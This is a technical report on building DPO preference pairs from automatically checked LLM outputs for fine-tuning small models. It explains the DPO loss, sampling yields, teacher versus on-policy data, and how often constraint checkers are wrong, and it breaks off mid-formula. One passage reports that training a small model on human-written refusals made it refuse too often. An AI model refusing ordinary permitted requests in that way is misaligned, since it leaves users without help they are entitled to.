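# Building preference pairs from automatically filtered LLM outputs for DPO fine-tuning of small models

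## Preference pairs, DPO and small language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled "better" and the other "worse". These labels originally came from people, but a program can also supply them. A large model writes many answers to each prompt, and the program checks each answer against requirements such as "each number in the summary appears in the source", then pairs answers that pass with answers that fail. This makes DPO practical for a team that wants a small model to do one job reliably but has no budget for human raters.

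### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The same numbers give the probability of any complete response, including one that somebody else wrote: multiply together the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product is tiny for text of any length, so practitioners take logarithms and add:

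$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response. A 60-token response with a log-probability of −42 averages −0.7 per token, or a probability of about one half at each step, yet the model would produce exactly this response less than once in a billion billion attempts. Because the log-probabilities of the tokens are added together, a long response usually has a lower total than a short one, whatever their quality.

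Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to raise the log-probability of a given set of responses. These responses may come from people or from a larger model. In the second case, the larger model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. SFT is good at teaching a model a format and basic instruction-following, but it can't make use of bad examples. If a developer generates ten summaries and finds invented figures in four of them, only the other six can be used for training. The SFT loss also depends only on the probability of each token in the given response. If the right token is "2019", the loss penalizes probability assigned to "2021" no more than probability assigned to a harmless rephrasing.

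### Preference pairs and human raters

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. "Chosen" means only that the response is the better of the two. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the difference.

The preference-pair format grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT. In classic RLHF, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its responses, and train a separate reward model to predict those comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers used human comparisons because qualities such as clarity or tact are hard to specify,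 and because picking the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a good one. In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, raters conversed with a model and marked their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred, not how strongly.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, prices a smaller contract at about $500,000, and warns that buyers will probably discard much of the early data. Raters also tend to prefer long answers, heavy formatting and agreement with their own opinions, and these preferences end up in the model.

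Most popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic, meaning that a strong language model, called an LLM judge, compares or scores the outputs of other models. Some tasks do not need a judge. In mathematics, code can compare a final answer with the known one, so a correct solution becomes the chosen response and an incorrect solution the rejected one. Lambert gives an example from instruction following, in which a model is asked for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, then for the poem without that rule. The first poem becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, and the prompt stored with the pair must contain the rule. A requirement like this, which a program can test without human judgment, is called a checkable constraint.

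The label is easy to produce and consistent, but it reflects only whether an output meets the constraint. In the goldfish example, the poem that obeyed the rule was also the better poem, though the way the pairs are built doesn't guarantee this.

### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A classifier, rather than people, labelled one set of pairs built from film reviews, so DPO has been used with automatic labels since its first paper.

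The derivation starts by supposing that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for its quality. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

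Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, and the argument below relies mainly on this property.

RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward while staying near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

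The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Because the reward is an imperfect proxy for quality, a model trained without the KL penalty tends to drift toward odd text that happens to score well. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

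This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then shows that the quantity is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best model is the reweighted reference:

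$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. Suppose only two responses exist, A with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and B with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. With beta at 1, the optimal model gives B a probability of 0.405. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises this to more than 0.999, because a low beta lets the reward override the reference almost completely.

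The formula is useless for direct computation. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and no computer can enumerate those. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so the reward of a response is, up to the $Z$ term, the logarithm of how much likelier the optimal model makes it than the reference model does. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. They share the same $Z(x)$, and the term cancels. The two-response example confirms it: with beta at 1, the log-ratio is 0.705 for B and −0.295 for A, and the gap between them is 1, the gap in reward.

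What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and to look for the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. That means minimising, on average over all pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which is the change in its log-probability since training began. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model toward the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

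Consider one pair with beta at 0.1, the default in the original paper. Training begins with the model identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Some steps later the log-probabilities have shifted:

| Response | Reference model | After training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −47 | −50 | −3 |

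The margin is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The model has become about seven times as likely to produce the chosen response and a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one.

The chosen response's log-probability was already five units higher under the reference model, but that lead does not lower the loss, which depends only on changes relative to the reference. Only the difference between the two changes matters, so the margin would also be 0.5 if both log-probabilities fell and the rejected one fell by five units more. With a beta of 0.01, the shifts in the table would give a margin of 0.05 and a loss of 0.668. The gap would have to widen by 50 units from its reference value for the loss to reach 0.474. Smaller values of beta therefore tend to make the model move further from its reference.

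Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. A weight scales this update and shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start of the example to 0.38 at the end. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly, relative to the reference, therefore get the largest weights.

Using a program to label preference pairs changes the meaning of the Bradley-Terry step but not its arithmetic. The Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement between human raters as noise around a real gap in reward, but a program always gives the same pair the same label. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs labelled by a fixed rule, and accordingly treat the formula as a criterion for fitting rather than a model of human choice. When the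 labels never vary, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the learning rate and the length of training determine how large the margin becomes.

DPO takes relatively little compute and memory. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, and the two from the reference model never change, so software can compute them once and store them. Lambert says this halves peak memory. DPO also generates no text during training, unlike reinforcement learning with checks, which samples and scores new responses throughout.

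### Two kinds of hallucination

Developers most often want a filter to catch fluent text that departs from the facts or from its source. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) divide such errors into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text. In their example, a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same article reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely within the year although clinical trials have begun, and a second summary adds that China has started trials.

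The added sentence about China may well be true. Extrinsic content can come from correct background knowledge, which is why Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world). Users tolerate very little hallucination of either kind in summaries and in text written from data tables, but they accept more in open conversation. When a question comes with no source, hallucination means a false statement.

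One of the two kinds is easier for a program to find. The only years in the article are 2019 and 2014, so code that compares numbers would flag 2021 but not the sentence about China.

Ji and colleagues note that a model can learn to write ungrounded text when the reference texts in its training data contain claims that their sources do not support. SFT on unfiltered outputs from a teacher carries this risk.

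### Why small models

The term "small language model" has no settled definition. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) mentions upper limits of 3, 7 and 24 billion parameters, and *Less Is More* (2026), on language models inside a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met this definition. A limit of about 10 billion suits this report because it includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models common in DPO experiments.

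Efficiency is the most obvious reason to use a small model. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion, and that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours. These estimates come from a position paper by the chip maker NVIDIA that argues for small models, but smaller models almost certainly do take fewer resources to serve.

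A small model can also run where the data is, so nothing has to go to an outside provider. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) studied models that extract relations between entities from text. A model with 360 million parameters needed about 120 milliseconds per extraction on an ordinary processor, and 3-billion-parameter models needed about 45 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. The study cautions that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, since logs, unsecured disks and telemetry can still leak data.

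However, small models lack some of the factual knowledge that larger ones have. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked them with an automated service, whose verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 94% of ratings. (Smith co-founded the service; the other authors ran that comparison.) The service fully verified 72% of the references from Llama's 405-billion-parameter model and could not verify 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%. The 1-billion-parameter version produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable, and eight of its nine references in political science were the same book with different years of publication. Across 16 models, size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of references.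 References require unusually exact recall, so these percentages may not apply to other kinds of facts.

Language skill appears to depend less on model size than factual knowledge does. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that large models scored roughly twice as high as small ones on tests of stored facts, while linguistic competence could hold steady at moderate sizes. Small models are therefore better suited to tasks where the prompt contains the facts, such as summarising a document or filling in a form from a letter. A few thousand preference pairs are unlikely to give a small model knowledge it lacks, but they may teach it to stick to the text in the prompt.

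Small models also have their own ways of failing. *Less Is More* reports that when they are asked to return JSON, they may wrap it in stray formatting marks, translate the field names, stop partway through, or return a valid structure with wrong values. A program can easily detect the first three failures, but detecting wrong values requires checking the content.

### The pipeline

Building preference pairs from filtered outputs takes five steps. First, a model generates several candidate responses for each prompt. The data is on-policy if the small model generates the responses itself, and off-policy if they come from any other source, such as a larger teacher model. Second, checks, which may be code or other models, test every candidate against the constraints. Third, a filter uses the results to keep, drop or relabel candidates. Fourth, a pairing rule picks a chosen and a rejected response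 for each prompt, which determines their contrast, the difference in their measured quality. Fifth, DPO trains the small model on the pairs.

In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) used a single 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B, for all five steps. For health questions, the model wrote 4,096 questions from medical articles and 32 candidate responses to each. It then wrote a short rubric for every question and graded the candidates against it from 0 to 2, so the main check was an LLM judge rather than code. The filter removed malformed candidates and malformed grading reports. Of the remaining candidates, the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, unless their scores were equal or their lengths differed by more than 100 words. The researchers then ran one pass of DPO with beta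 set to 0.01.

For the base model, only 1,381 of the 4,096 questions remained after filtering, with about 11 usable candidates each. An instruction-tuned version of the same model kept 2,667 questions and about 24 candidates each, presumably because it produced fewer malformed outputs. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, training raised the base model's score from 26.7 to 29.6 and the instruction-tuned model's from 40.4 to 41.1. The team repeated the procedure with general instructions and tested the results on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable writing constraints such as word limits, where the base model rose from 31.8 to 36.7 and the instruction-tuned one from 70.3 to 72.3. The gains were modest, and smaller for the instruction-tuned model on both benchmarks.

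## Prompting models for candidate responses

A pipeline that filters by checkable constraints needs prompts that contain them. It also needs varied responses to each prompt, because a prompt yields no preference pair if all its responses pass or all fail.

### Making the prompts

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, wrote 23 checkable constraints, such as a maximum word length, a required sentence, or a last line that begins with "TL;DR" and sums up the response. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to build prompts around them in five steps:

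1. The model takes prompts from an existing dataset, such as IFEval, and removes their constraints. This leaves plain requests, such as "write a short story".
2. With some of these as examples, the model writes new plain requests, 20 at a time.
3. A small embedding model turns each request into a vector, and the researchers discard new requests whose vectors are too similar to another request's.
4. A program picks four, five or six constraints at random, avoiding combinations that contradict each other, and fills in their details. Some details, such as a number of words, are random. Llama writes those that depend on the request, such as a sentence that the story must contain.
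5. Llama rewrites the request so that it states the constraints in ordinary language.

This gave 47,198 prompts, split almost evenly among the three constraint counts. The constraints exist as data before they are rewritten as prose, so the checking code doesn't have to interpret the prompt. The last step, the rewrite, is the weak point, because if it drops a constraint, the check will fail responses for breaking a rule that isn't in the prompt.

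Compatible constraints can still make a prompt very hard. One of the prompts asks for a story about a boy lost in a shopping mall. The story must include at least seven words of 12 or more characters but no word longer than 12, so those seven words must have exactly 12. Each sentence must also have more words than the one before, and the required opening sentence already has 26. The researchers tested the results on IFEval, which combines at most three constraints, and they used more in their training prompts partly to keep them distinct from that benchmark.

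The second step relies on a model to vary its own requests, but Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, note that simple prompting tends to produce similar requests that cover subjects unevenly. They instead used a taxonomy of 724 subjects from China's catalogue of undergraduate programmes. For each subject, a model lists types of question, refines their descriptions and writes prompts to match. It then checks that each prompt is complete, which catches requests to summarise a missing article. Another check catches tasks that a language model can't do, such as actions in the physical world. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts this way and DeepSeek-V2 wrote 50,929. Both sets had nearly the same mix of disciplines, so the mix seems to depend more on the taxonomy than on the model.

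A small model can also learn to write its own prompts. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe one method, SynPO, in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to turn three keywords into a prompt, using 18,000 existing prompts as examples. Two keywords came from the target prompt and the third from a different one, which taught the model to ignore words that don't fit. They then drew keywords from web pages and generated 50,000 new prompts for each round of training. In a sample of 1,000, these prompts resembled one another less than those in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset with responses from many models. Low similarity is a weak test, however, because incoherent prompts would also do well on it.

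For a narrow task, prompts can come from the documents the model will work with. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) split IBM's 46-page code of conduct into 78 passages and used a larger model, Mixtral, to write questions and answers about them. After basic filtering they had about 164,000 preference samples, or more than 2,000 per passage, many presumably near-repeats. They requested five examples per call to save computation, but warn that requesting too many at once leads to hallucinated and malformed output.

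### Sampling and revising responses

The simplest way to get several candidates is to run one model on the same prompt repeatedly. The responses differ only if the software picks tokens at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At temperature $T$, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so at a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens become 0.94 and 0.06. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same response and can't produce a preference pair.

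Kim and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 from Llama 3.1 8B, the student model they later trained. They also tried a tree search, which extends partial responses in several directions and so produces candidates with the same opening. To make SFT data, Padhi and colleagues used random sampling to get varied questions and greedy decoding to keep the answers close to the passage.

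Using several models is another way to vary the responses. Jin and colleagues collected a response to every prompt from each of 65 models, ranging from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. Their LLM judges compared responses two at a time, and 65 responses make 2,080 possible pairs. To reduce that number, the researchers sorted the responses into five clusters by embedding and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's, which left ten pairs. A check written in code would make this step unnecessary, because it scores each response separately.

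A model can also produce the better response by revising the worse one. An early example is *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024), which prompted Mixtral to answer a question, criticise its answer as harmful or unethical, and then rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. But about 18% of the revisions failed a safety check by GPT-3.5, so many pairs had an unsafe chosen response.

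Gallego kept these pairs and changed the loss. A second model scores both responses, and the scores set a weight $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = -\tau \log \sigma(m) - (1-\tau)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad \tau = \frac{s_{\text{revised}}}{s_{\text{revised}} + s_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin. If the revision scores 4 and the original scores 1, $\tau$ is 0.8 and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin. If the scores are equal, the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference from the pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary DPO raised the safety score of one 7-billion-parameter model from 0.04 to 0.94, and the new loss (rDPO) raised it to 0.98. For another model of the same size, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.86 with DPO and 0.96 with rDPO. GPT-3.5 both scored the training pairs and graded the results, which may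 make rDPO look better than it is. A pipeline with a filter can drop the failed revisions instead.

### How many samples a prompt needs

Suppose that each response to a prompt passes the check with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ responses pass with probability $p^N$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Otherwise there is at least one of each, so the probability of getting a pair is

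$$P(\text{pair}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Samples per prompt | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 20% | Pass rate 5% | Pass rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 | 99% | 83% | 34% | 8% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 81% | 28% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% | 47% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the model gets right 99% of the time yields pairs as rarely as one that it gets wrong 99% of the time. When passes are rare, you need about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of getting a pair, which is 60 samples at a pass rate of 5% and 300 at 1%.

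Before training, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in 28% of its responses to Kim and colleagues' four-constraint test prompts and in 7% of its responses to their six-constraint prompts. With eight samples per prompt, the formula gives yields of 93% and 46%. Actual yields would be lower because these pass rates are averages over prompts of varying difficulty. For example, if half the prompts have a pass rate of 39% and the other half 1%, the average is 20%. The formula gives a yield of 83% for that average, but eight samples would produce a pair for only 53% of the prompts. A developer should therefore estimate the pass rate for each prompt in a small trial run.

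A chosen response does not have to meet every constraint. Kim and colleagues scored each response by the fraction of constraints it met, and formed pairs from two specified scores, such as four constraints met against one. If a response gets the higher score with probability $a$ and the lower score with probability $b$, the probability of a pair is

$$1 - (1-a)^N - (1-b)^N + (1-a-b)^N$$

With $a$ at 5%, $b$ at 10% and eight samples, this is 18%. If any lower score could serve as the rejected response, it would be 34%. Stricter contrast rules therefore require more samples.

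When prompts are easy to obtain, it can be better to use more of them with fewer samples each. At a pass rate of 5%, 6,400 responses yield a pair for about 96 prompts if spread over 100, and for about 269 if spread over 800. However, small samples skew the data towards prompts of middling difficulty and leave fewer responses to choose from. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra samples levelled off at around 32 per prompt.

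Mixing models also yields more pairs. Two samples from a teacher with a 95% pass rate form a pair only 10% of the time. One sample from that teacher and one from a student with a 40% pass rate form a pair 59% of the time, though the teacher's response is usually the chosen one.

### The student's own responses or a teacher's

A stronger teacher is most useful when the student's responses almost never pass the filter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, point out that if good responses are missing from the data, DPO has no direct signal to make them more likely. Finding them by sampling a weak student more often takes a lot of compute, and it fails if the student's pass rate is zero.

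The case for on-policy data begins with DPO's formula for the optimal model, which multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, goes further and argues that the gradient vanishes when the reference model would never produce the chosen response. In this strict form, the argument does not apply to ordinary training, because a language model gives every response some probability and the log-ratio starts at zero however small that probability is.

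A weaker version of the argument holds. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a teacher's 100-token response from −300 to −250, while the rejected response's log-probability stays the same. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is then 5 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so DPO has almost stopped learning from it. But the average probability per token has only risen from about 5% to 8%, and the student is still very unlikely to write anything like the teacher's response.

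In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to refuse dangerous requests. For the chosen responses, they tried refusals written by people and refusals that the model wrote itself when a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) told it to refuse. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their tokens low probability on average. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, while training on its own refusals did not. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

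Wording may also have played a part. The human-written example apologises and invites another question without mentioning the request, so it would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal, by contrast, says that it cannot help create computer viruses. Either way, the system prompt is useful because it gets good responses from a student that would rarely give them without it.

*CroCo* (2026) compared DPO on a model's own responses with DPO on another model's responses, using tasks in several languages. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the data rather than its quality, but aya-3B has only 3 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about responses from a strong teacher model.

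Results differ for other models. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five students with DPO on either the student's own responses or existing UltraFeedback responses from other models. All prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the same small preference model labelled all the pairs. The researchers tested the students on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and the win rate is corrected for length. The table gives the win rates after one round of training. The last column shows how often the preference model favoured the student's responses over those from other models before training.

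| Student | Before training | Trained on other models' responses | Trained on its own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Only Llama, by far the strongest student, did better with its own responses. The two smallest models got worse when trained on their own, although differences of a point or two at such low win rates may not mean much. Dong and colleagues started from the same Zephyr model and found a wider gap. Training on UltraFeedback pairs raised its win rate from 6.6 to 21.5. Training on rankings of five of its own responses per prompt gave a win rate of 6.5 after one round and 11.6 after four.

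The best source of responses can change during training. After Zephyr had trained for one round on other models' responses from UltraFeedback, a second round on its own (on-policy) responses raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, while a second round on UltraFeedback raised it only to 23.8. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples to learn what good responses look like, and that quality matters more later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3 8B, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these added 5.4 points, less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. In the second, they added 8.6 points, more than UltraFeedback's 3.0 but less than the 12.5 from Zephyr's own responses. Quality therefore explains only part of the advantage of on-policy data in the second round.

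The last column of the table can also be used to choose which responses to train on. If the preference model rates the student's responses above the other models' more than half the time, the developer uses the student's, and otherwise the other models'. This rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, covering five students at three points in training each. With checkable constraints, a developer could compare pass rates instead, which would take very little compute but wouldn't measure qualities that the checks don't cover.

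Many pipelines combine responses from the model being trained with responses from other models. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, replacing some of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, although a truthfulness score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were weaker, the win rate rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% brought no further gain in either case.

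Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, used a similar mix for much larger models (35 and 115 billion parameters). They took one greedy response from each of several outside models and multiple high-temperature responses from their own. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, favoring their own model's response in a tie, and took rejected responses only from their own model.

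SynPO draws on both the student and a much stronger teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, for each chosen response. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the student on 18,000 examples from the teacher so that it could rewrite the student's drafts to resemble the teacher's answers. They used the rewritten drafts as chosen responses, so the student and its copy wrote every response in the pairs. Four rounds of training with a variant of DPO that needs no reference model raised the same Zephyr model's win rate from 6.6% to 34.0%.

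## Constraints that a program can check

The simplest checks are a few lines of code that inspect the form of a response or, if the response is a program, run it. They take almost no compute to run, but when there are thousands of different constraints, another language model usually has to write the checks, and it can make mistakes.

### Checks on form and behaviour

Most checks on a response's form either count something or search for something. A length check splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces, and a keyword check looks for a required or forbidden word. Even these simple checks require decisions, such as whether "well-known" is one word or two, and whether "start" satisfies a requirement to use the word "art". Code that only looks for a forbidden letter will accept an empty response.

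Other checks test structure. Suppose a small model reads invoices and must return a JSON object with the supplier, date and total. A verification function, which takes a response and returns true or false, could look like this:

```
function valid_invoice(response):
    try:
        data = parse_json(response)
    on error:
        return false
    if data is not an object:
        return false
    if keys(data) != {"supplier", "date", "total"}:
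        return false
    return is_date(data.date) and is_number(data.total)
```

The function catches stray formatting marks, cut-off output and translated field names, but it still returns true if the model writes 1250 for an invoice total of 1520.

When the response is code, a program can check it with unit tests, which run the code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, collected programming problems and test examples from sites such as LeetCode. They sampled eight solutions per problem from the student, then picked one passing and one failing solution at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. After DPO, CodeQwen1.5 7B solved 87.8% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, up from 82.9%. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 76.8% to 78.7% and CodeLlama 7B from 39.0% to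 42.7%. All three also improved by 2.5 to 5.5 points on a version of the benchmark with dozens of times more tests, so the gains did not come only from wrong solutions that the original tests missed.

A pipeline can use different rules for different skills. *Skill Weaving* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has Llama 3.1 8B answer prompts from several domains, then filters the responses into helpful and harmful ones for online DPO. The filter checks for misread instructions in dialogue, contradictions in reasoning and failed tests in code. Of these, only failed tests are plainly something a short program can detect. The rules are meant to catch only clear errors. The published scores are for the whole system, which also merges and compresses the specialised models, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

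### Scoring several constraints at once

A prompt with $m$ constraints needs a way to combine $m$ verdicts. Let $v_i(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not. The two usual scores are the share of constraints that the response meets and an all-or-nothing score:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i(y), \qquad a(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} v_i(y)$$

A response that meets four of five constraints scores 0.8 if scored by the share of constraints met, and 0 if scored all-or-nothing. Kim and colleagues used the first method.

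The gap between the two scores grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, its average share is 90% for any $m$, but it meets every constraint 81% of the time when there are two and only 53% of the time when there are six. Benchmark results therefore depend heavily on which score the researchers report.

The share also gives every constraint the same weight. A response that meets four rules on length and wording but isn't valid JSON scores 0.8, even though software that needs JSON can't use it. Easy constraints also inflate the score. An empty response meets "at most 50 words", "no bullet points" and "avoid the letter S", so it would score 0.75 on a prompt with those three constraints and a harder one that it fails. A sensible compromise is to make the essential constraints compulsory and use the share only to rank the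 responses that meet them.

### How often the checks are wrong

A check produces a false positive when it accepts a response that breaks the constraint, and a false negative when it rejects a response that meets the constraint. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors in reinforcement learning and finds that which kind of error a check tends to make depends on what it tests and who wrote it. Rules that compare a mathematical answer with a known one almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. Test suites for programs tend to accept wrong code because they try too few inputs.

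Programs that check writing constraints seem to err mostly by rejecting responses that meet them. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, a person judged 100 responses without seeing the program's verdicts. The person agreed with all 53 of the program's passes but found that it had wrongly rejected eight of the other 47. At that rate, about one in six responses available for the rejected side of a preference pair would have done what the prompt asked.

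Many of these errors come from the code that prepares the text for the check. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 36 constraints, in which Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined samples of near misses and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. Models had to put their answers between tags, but the benchmark's code read the first tagged passage instead of the last. When a model quoted the instructions before answering, the code checked the quotation instead of the answer. This bug alone affected at least 7,581 scores.

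An LLM judge is not a safe substitute for code, even for simple rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) compared several existing verification methods and found that each had a false-positive or false-negative rate of around 10%. GPT-4.1 often miscounted words. The study's own system, in which GPT-4.1 writes and calls checking code, made far fewer errors, but all 23 of its false positives occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the check. Ordinary code can avoid this error by passing the response to the check unchanged.

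The effect of these errors on preference pairs depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose that a share $p$ of responses really meet the constraint, and that the check has a false-positive rate $f$ and a false-negative rate $g$. If the pipeline picks one passing and one failing response at random, then

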